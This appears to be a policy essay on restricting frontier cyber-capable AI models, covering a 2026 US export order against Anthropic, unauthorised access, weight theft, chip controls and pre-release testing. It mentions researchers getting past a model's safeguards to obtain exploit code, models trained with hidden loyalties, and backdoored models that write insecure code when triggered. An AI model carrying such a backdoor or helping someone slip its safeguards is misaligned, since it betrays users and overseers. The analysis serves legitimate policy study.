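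Even a 30-week head start helps only if software makers use it. The NCSC's review in November found that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, which suggests that many did. No comparable group of software makers went without Mythos, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the head start and how much from better models in general.

### The June export order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and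 Mythos 5 for everyone.

The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and made the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, all of them could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, the Associated Press reported. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

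The White House was already worried about who had the model. Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 recipients for government approval and then added 50 more, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. One addition was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, whose parent group has extensive interests in China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the White House asked Anthropic to remove the company and that Anthropic did so at once.

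On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and it lifted the order four days later. Some early partners had kept access to Mythos Preview throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join Glasswing when the order came. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how Brussels then had to negotiate with the White House as well as Anthropic. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, when newer versions already existed. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also reports that neither ENISA nor, according to an insider, Britain's AI Security Institute received Mythos 5.1. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands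 responded to the order by calling for more control over the models their countries depend on.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, compares the embargo with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry was acting commerce secretary during the leaks and saw Europeans start looking for alternatives to American technology. By 2026, 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 AI projects meant to reduce their dependence on others, and Kerry expects the embargo to make countries want that independence more.

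This is a drawback of guarding a few models like military secrets. Allies who can't count on access have a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models or to build their own frontier models, which would give spies more companies to steal from. The order also would not have stopped a state that had already stolen the weights from running them while ENISA waited.

### Do restricted holdings stay restricted?

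Anthropic always meant the group to grow. It went from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and by October security teams could apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools eventually.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without an invitation on the day it was announced, through a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for hacking, and Anthropic saw no sign that its systems were affected. The group still had access when Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later.

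*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, as saying that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". Simple arithmetic supports his view. If 3,000 people had access and each had a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 per cent.

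Lindner went further and concluded that China must have gained access too. That is plausible for access to the service, since a spy agency could recruit a contractor more easily than a chat group could. But the group had only a login, which Anthropic could cancel, and no copy of the weights.

The US government has lost control of a closely held hacking capability before. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools it had taken from the NSA. After trying to auction the rest and attracting few bids, it gave away EternalBlue in April 2017. This program exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. In May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, ransomware that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya,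 an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. Many computers still lacked the patch when WannaCry struck 59 days after its release and when NotPetya struck 105 days after.

The NSA, which would be an obvious choice to help protect an AI company's weights, could not keep its own tools secret. But the two governments that did the damage both used a published tool even though they had skilled hackers, which suggests that publication can help even capable states.

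The NSA's tools had caused much less disruption when another state had them. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a hacking group widely linked to China had used versions of some of the tools from March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released theirs. The group used them against a small number of targets, and no worldwide outbreak followed.

Leaked weights would be harder to defend against than EternalBlue. Installing Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue, but nobody can patch a leaked model, and it can keep finding new flaws. The largest models would be harder to run, though, because they need dozens of expensive chips, and EternalBlue would run on a laptop.

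A state that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the model to the state's rivals, and to software makers who could use it to repair the flaws the state hoped to exploit. Criminals might use it against the state's own companies, just as WannaCry infected many computers in Russia and China. Selling the weights would carry similar risks, since the buyer could copy and resell them.

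These reasons are weaker for some states than for others. A government with too few chips to make much use of a stolen model would give up less by publishing it, and would deprive a richer rival of its exclusive advantage. North Korea, which uses hacking to raise money, might prefer to sell. Many people suspected, though nobody has proved, that Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers. If so, a state has already chosen to publish stolen capabilities. A spy agency's employees could also leak a stolen model against its wishes.

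### Power in the holders' hands

The chosen holders could also misuse the model themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try.

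The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. A coup can fail because soldiers won't shoot or officials won't carry out orders. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others then rely on, perhaps throughout a government or an army.
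- A few people could keep the most powerful abilities to themselves and use them to build up their position until they were strong enough to take over.

The third of these is the most relevant to restricted release. Anthropic said in April that models like Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the scenario is no longer remote in one of the areas that matter. A company that had such a model a year before anyone else, or a government that had it alone, could break into the systems of courts, newspapers and political opponents.

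Publishing the weights would end exclusive access and let outsiders search for hidden loyalties, although these may be very hard to detect. It would do much less to constrain a leader with a loyal AI workforce. Anyone could have the weights, but running fifty million instances would cost about $2.5 billion a day on the earlier estimate, which only a government or a giant company could afford. Publication would also do less to prevent domestic surveillance, which doesn't require the best model.

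Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, write and enforce rules against misuse, and have auditors look for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These remedies stop short of publishing the model's weights, so a parliament and a supreme court could both have the best model without a ransomware gang getting it too.

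Mark Zuckerberg gave a broader answer in an essay on 10 August 2026. Two years earlier he had argued that China would steal closed models anyway, but now his main argument was about concentration. He told Axios in an interview for *Zuckerberg* that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about any other risk people discuss. He thinks giving everyone the technology empowers individuals and provides checks and balances. He also warned that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign models get ahead.

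Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, the same day and promised to release those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Access to weights would still leave people very unequal. Zuckerberg's plan for Meta's paid services includes an auction for computing power, so those who can pay more will presumably get more. He also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user's AI agent is doing. This would protect dissidents from Meta and from any government that pressures it, but it would also hide criminals.

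Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report some replies to the essay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to pause advanced AI development, pointed to recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open models but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

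During contract talks in early 2026, Anthropic tried to limit how the US Defense Department could use its model, Claude. The department wanted it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. According to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026), the department responded in late February by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with six months to phase out existing systems.

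Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by April the White House was nonetheless negotiating to use Mythos Preview across the government. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly already had it.

Some defence officials argued that Anthropic's conditions proved it might not be available when the military needed it, which Anthropic denies. There is a democratic case for the officials' position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. The Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* quotes Dario Amodei's answer that he wanted allied governments to use the technology to defend democracies but did not want it "turned on our own people", whether by autocracies "or our own governments".

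If Anthropic had published the weights, the Pentagon could have downloaded the model without negotiating and used it for anything, including the two purposes Anthropic refused. Open release prevents a company from using access to a model as leverage over a government, but it also removes one of the few outside limits on what that government does with the model.

### Who can cut off a holder?

Supporters of restriction reply that a developer can monitor a few accountable holders and disconnect any that misbehave, which nobody can do with the general public. The events of 2026 partly support this. SK Telecom lost its access as soon as the White House asked. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and applied it to every Fable 5 user at once. A developer that had published the weights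 could not have withdrawn access or added the classifier to every copy. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards.

Monitoring sometimes fails. Anthropic did not stop the forum group during its first two weeks, even though only about 50 organisations were supposed to have the model. Of the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September, only one, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they don't show how much misuse it found overall or how much it missed.

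The power to disconnect a holder can also be used badly. The reported concern about SK Telecom was its parent's business in China, and nobody publicly accused the carrier of misusing the model. The order of 12 June cut off hospitals, banks and allied governments over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that this order did not meet that standard.

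The reply is weakest for the holders that Davidson and colleagues worry about most. A developer can disconnect a bank, but a government is the only outsider that could disconnect the developer's own staff from a model on the developer's servers. The government is also difficult to restrain. Anthropic has promised US agencies early access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. These commitments let officials check on the company without giving anyone oversight of the officials.

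For now, the government can halt Anthropic's sales overnight and Anthropic can refuse some uses, so each can limit the other a little. Defence officials who doubt they can rely on Anthropic have a reason to want a copy of the weights on their own network, where Anthropic could neither see how they used the model nor take it away.

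## Which measures address which threat?

Most proposed measures slow either states or small attackers, but not both. Chip export controls, for example, hinder a government that wants to train a rival to the best American models, but not a gang that rents 64 chips for an afternoon. The table compares seven measures by how much they would slow each kind of attacker and how much they would burden defenders.

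| Measure | Sophisticated adversaries | Opportunistic attackers | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory weight security | Slows most states, perhaps not the strongest | Little effect, except by preventing leaks | Small for those who use the model on the developer's servers |
| Chip export controls | Slow training and large-scale use, but not work on a small cluster | Little effect, except by delaying open models from China | Large only where defenders can't buy chips |
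| Action against distillation | Slows China, though nobody knows by how much | Delays some of the open models they use | More identity checks and refusals |
| Compulsory testing before release | No effect on models a state trains in secret | Slows them if a bad result can stop a release | A wait for new models |
| Limits on publishing weights | Slow states that have few other routes | Slow them until a foreign developer publishes something comparable | Large for those who need a private copy |
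| Bans on using Chinese open models | Don't slow them, but may keep out backdoors | No effect | Loss of cheap, adaptable tools |
| Hardening of likely targets | Slows them, but less if they know of secret flaws | Slows them a great deal | Money and staff time |

### Weight security

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that a rival superpower can probably steal American models, but they oppose publishing the most dangerous ones. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They think trying to keep a superpower out could take years and would drive away talent. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of the other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance.

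They would therefore protect weights only against well-resourced terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle. They worry less about theft by a rival superpower than about the publication of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are far more likely than states to make biological weapons.

For the great powers, "Superintelligence Strategy" relies on deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might corrupt the training run, attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or in the worst case bomb it. Since every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. But rivals can only sabotage a project they have noticed, and it would be hard to notice a government running a stolen model on a hundred chips to look for software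 flaws. Deterrence therefore addresses the race for the most powerful AI, but not the harm that a few instances of a model can do.

The plan also has a gap in its defences against small states. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny dangerous models to "rogue actors", including small pariah states as well as terrorists. North Korea fits that description, but its hackers are good enough to threaten a company that defends against only terrorists and insiders. Keeping them out would require security closer to SL4, which would also make theft harder for larger powers. A law requiring SL4 could therefore slow most states without the near-total isolation of SL5.

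Opportunistic attackers couldn't steal a frontier model anyway, so the law would affect them only by preventing leaks. It would do little to hinder defenders, because most of them don't need the weights. It would mostly inconvenience the developer's own researchers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that a developer could, with little effort, make theft less attractive by announcing that it had planted backdoors in its weights. These are secret triggers that would make a stolen copy misbehave. The thief would have to worry about them even if the developer was bluffing.

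### Could secure weights speed up a race?

Strong weight security may encourage states to race, because a lead is worth more when it is harder to steal. Suppose two governments are racing to build a decisive model, and each values having it alone at 100, its rival having it alone at −100, and both having it at 0. If the loser has a 90 per cent chance of quickly stealing the winner's model, winning is worth 10 on average and losing −10, a difference of 20. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 30 per cent, winning is worth 70 and losing −70, a difference of 140, or seven times as much. The figures are invented, but any cut in the chance of theft widens the gap between winning and losing in this way.

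A secure lead could also make the leader more cautious. A developer that is a year ahead can spend some of that year testing its model, but only if a spy can't erase the lead by stealing the weights. The effect on companies may be small, however, because they compete for customers whether or not anyone is stealing from them.

The government that is behind has no such reason to slow down. If it can't steal the leader's model, it can spend more on its own or try to sabotage the leader's. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that security strong enough to stop a superpower would make such escalation more likely.

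This objection is strongest against security that would keep out China and very weak against security that would keep out North Korea or a criminal syndicate, because neither of those could win the race.

### Chips

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei supported chip controls, action against distillation and compulsory testing. He would bar sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He calls these chip controls the most direct way to prevent authoritarian governments from building more powerful models than America's. They would also help a little against criminals and terrorists, because developers outside the reach of US law would produce fewer powerful models.

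Hendrycks and colleagues want to control chips mainly to keep them from rogue actors. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Licences would record who has each chip, and inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips. The chips could also report where they are. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server's message within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of it. A chip that turned up in the wrong country could shut itself down.

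Helen Toner wrote her essay partly in reply to this plan. She considers export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She thinks chip tracking might also help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI, though it needs much more technical work.

Almost anyone can rent a small cluster to run a model, but a state that wants to automate research or analyse everybody's video needs millions of chips, and it can't hide that need. Chip controls therefore work best against threats that grow with the number of copies of a model running.

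### Distillation

Amodei also wants the government to deter industrial-scale distillation. Many of the companies he accuses of it publish their models, so stopping the distillation would delay criminals, as well as the Chinese state, in getting more capable models.

Blocking fraudulent accounts may not be enough. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American firms were themselves helping to supply the data used to train those models. They want to penalize companies that extract capabilities illicitly, but many of those companies are in China, where American courts have little power over them.

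Stricter controls on American services would hinder defenders. A developer looking for distillation has to be suspicious of customers who send huge numbers of requests or hide their location, and some of those customers are security researchers. Theft becomes more attractive as other routes close, so action against distillation works better when combined with stronger weight security.

### Testing before release

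Amodei's third measure would require testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking ability, biological danger and misalignment (a tendency to pursue goals its developer didn't intend). Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous, instead of deciding this in advance.

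Testing a model before release slows an attacker only if someone can act on a bad result. If testing misses a danger in a closed model, the developer may still be able to fix it after release by adding a classifier or closing accounts. For an open model, testing before release is the last chance to catch the danger. Testers would also have to remove the open model's safeguards first, because an attacker can do the same. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

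David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposes any approval agency. He calls the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as warning that models would wait in long queues and that China would not accept the same constraints. According to Sacks, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

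Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, and that China already regulates the labelling of AI-generated content more strictly than the United States does. Amodei adds that the rules he supports exempt smaller companies. The restaurant comparison fairly answers the claim that regulation ends competition. The point about China is weaker, because a labelling rule doesn't delay a release.

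A delay for pre-release testing matters more the longer it lasts. Open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so a 30-day test would use up only part of the American lead, while a year-long test could use up all of it. Defenders would also have to wait, unless the developer gave them the model during the test.

Hendrycks and colleagues take a middle position. They want compulsory government testing, partly because much of what testers need to know about weapons is classified, but they don't want licences. They argue that best practice changes too quickly for licensing and that few agencies have the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. This could discourage American companies from publishing weights, since they would be liable for copies they can't monitor, but it would do much less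 to discourage a company with no assets in the United States.

The US government has chosen voluntary testing. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a framework by 1 August under which developers could work with the government before releasing a frontier model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Under the order, nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the voluntary approach and a testing period of only 30 days, while others had pushed for compulsory tests.

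On 4 August, Axios reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It left out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Nine days later, the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

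The government had still not published the framework in mid-October. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, and calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The June export order against Anthropic had already shown that a government can stop a release without a formal licensing scheme.

### Limits on publishing weights

Limits on publishing weights would do the most to slow opportunistic attackers who have no other way to get a model, and would also slow poorer states. They would do the most harm to defenders who need a private copy, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems.

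Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They draw on the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries joined partly because a weapon that reproduces itself threatens everyone. The agreement would not affect most open models.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) goes further and proposes that developers publish advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. This would shift the burden of proof from critics of a release to the developer. Safeguards in the model would be poor evidence, since people can remove them. The developer would have to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability, or that defences outside the model, such as screening of DNA orders, would stop an attacker who had the model.

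**Foreign developers.** A limit in one country doesn't bind developers in another. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In a case the House chairs describe, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it but not what it publishes.

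An American limit would therefore delay attackers only if an American company wanted to publish something better than the best Chinese open model. In early December 2026, the best American open model trailed the closed models by 84 days more than the best Chinese one did, so a ban on publishing it would have delayed hardly anyone. A ban on publishing the best closed American models would matter much more, but their developers aren't planning to publish them.

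China could do more to slow foreign criminals than the United States could. The House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Amodei thinks China might also cooperate on testing for biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument, using an example from the 1990s, when the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them.

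The United States has tried once to control weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule exempted published weights because the department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. A developer could therefore publish its weights without a licence, even if it would have needed one to send them privately to a foreign partner.

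The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a spy would have no reason to steal a model worse than one he could download. As open models improved, this exemption would have covered more closed models. It was sensible to account for open substitutes, but the exemption meant that a foreign company could loosen American controls by releasing a better open model.

The threshold would also have become outdated. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer in December 2026 could match a January 2025 model that took 10^26 calculations to train with about a seventh as many, well below the limit. The rule was aimed at states and did nothing about opportunistic attackers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before companies had to comply.

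US policy since then has been to promote American open models and discourage Chinese ones. Sacks has publicly championed open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that a bill moving through Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

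**Risk to liberty.** In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that limits on publication tend to grow. If open models are only months behind closed ones, a government that wanted to deny people a capability would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and perhaps what researchers may share. They compare this with the US government's attempt to control the export of encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

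The comparison with encryption is imperfect because encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a model that can find flaws in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank. But the essay makes a good case that anyone who proposes a limit should specify where it ends.

Toner similarly complains that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when she presses them, to want only a delay of a year or two before dangerous capabilities become public. A temporary limit would need far less surveillance than a permanent one.

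### Bans on using Chinese models

The House chairs spent seven months looking into how American businesses use Chinese open-weight models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of their 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an American open-weight programme and a "bill of materials" showing which models a product contains.

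Senator Tom Cotton has asked for a similar ban for government agencies and contractors, arguing in a letter that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances" (Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*). A company can avoid sending data to China by running a downloaded model on its own computers. But a model with a backdoor could write insecure code when a prompt identified a particular customer, and a test would miss this unless it included the trigger.

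A ban on business use wouldn't slow an attacker of either kind. Amodei points out that the people who misuse these models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and the chairs' own example supports him. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Restricting which models companies like Airbnb may use would not have prevented those break-ins.

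The chairs are mainly worried about the spread of Chinese models through open release and low prices. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, distinguishes this from the Chinese state's direct use of AI. The spread of these models makes other countries dependent on China and gives Chinese spies more systems to exploit. The chairs compare it with the spread of telecommunications equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models would be harder to remove, because anyone can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product.

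That is a reasonable case for keeping Chinese models out of a power grid's control systems, but a weaker one for keeping them away from defenders in general. Hugging Face fell back on GLM-5.2, which is a Chinese model. A contractor in the same position would need a good enough American open model, which is one reason the chairs want the government to support one.

### Hardening likely targets

Hardening means making an attack harder to carry out or easier to recover from. It works whether the attacker stole, downloaded or trained the model. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with access controls, which rely on a single barrier that could fail all at once if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

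Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed other software many unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found far more flaws than a person could. Nobody restricted them, and they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds taking major websites offline. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now.

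For these places, they propose AI-assisted attack drills and wider use of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Toner adds plans for recovering from a large attack. These measures would help most against small attackers, since standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026. A state could still use flaws nobody else knows about, but it would have fewer easy ways in and have to use up its best tools more often.

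In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts test these checks by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. Toner also suggests better disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses at once. Some of these measures would take years, while open models trail closed ones by only a few months. That is a reason to start before a dangerous model exists and to value any delay. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

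Hardening takes no tools away from defenders, but somebody has to pay for it and do the work. The June executive order set up a clearing house for software flaws and promised state and local authorities more access to defensive AI tools. But open-source maintainers were already receiving reports faster than they could fix the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect this work because Congress must fund it, agencies must cooperate and thousands of organisations must act, while a president can restrict a single AI company with one order.
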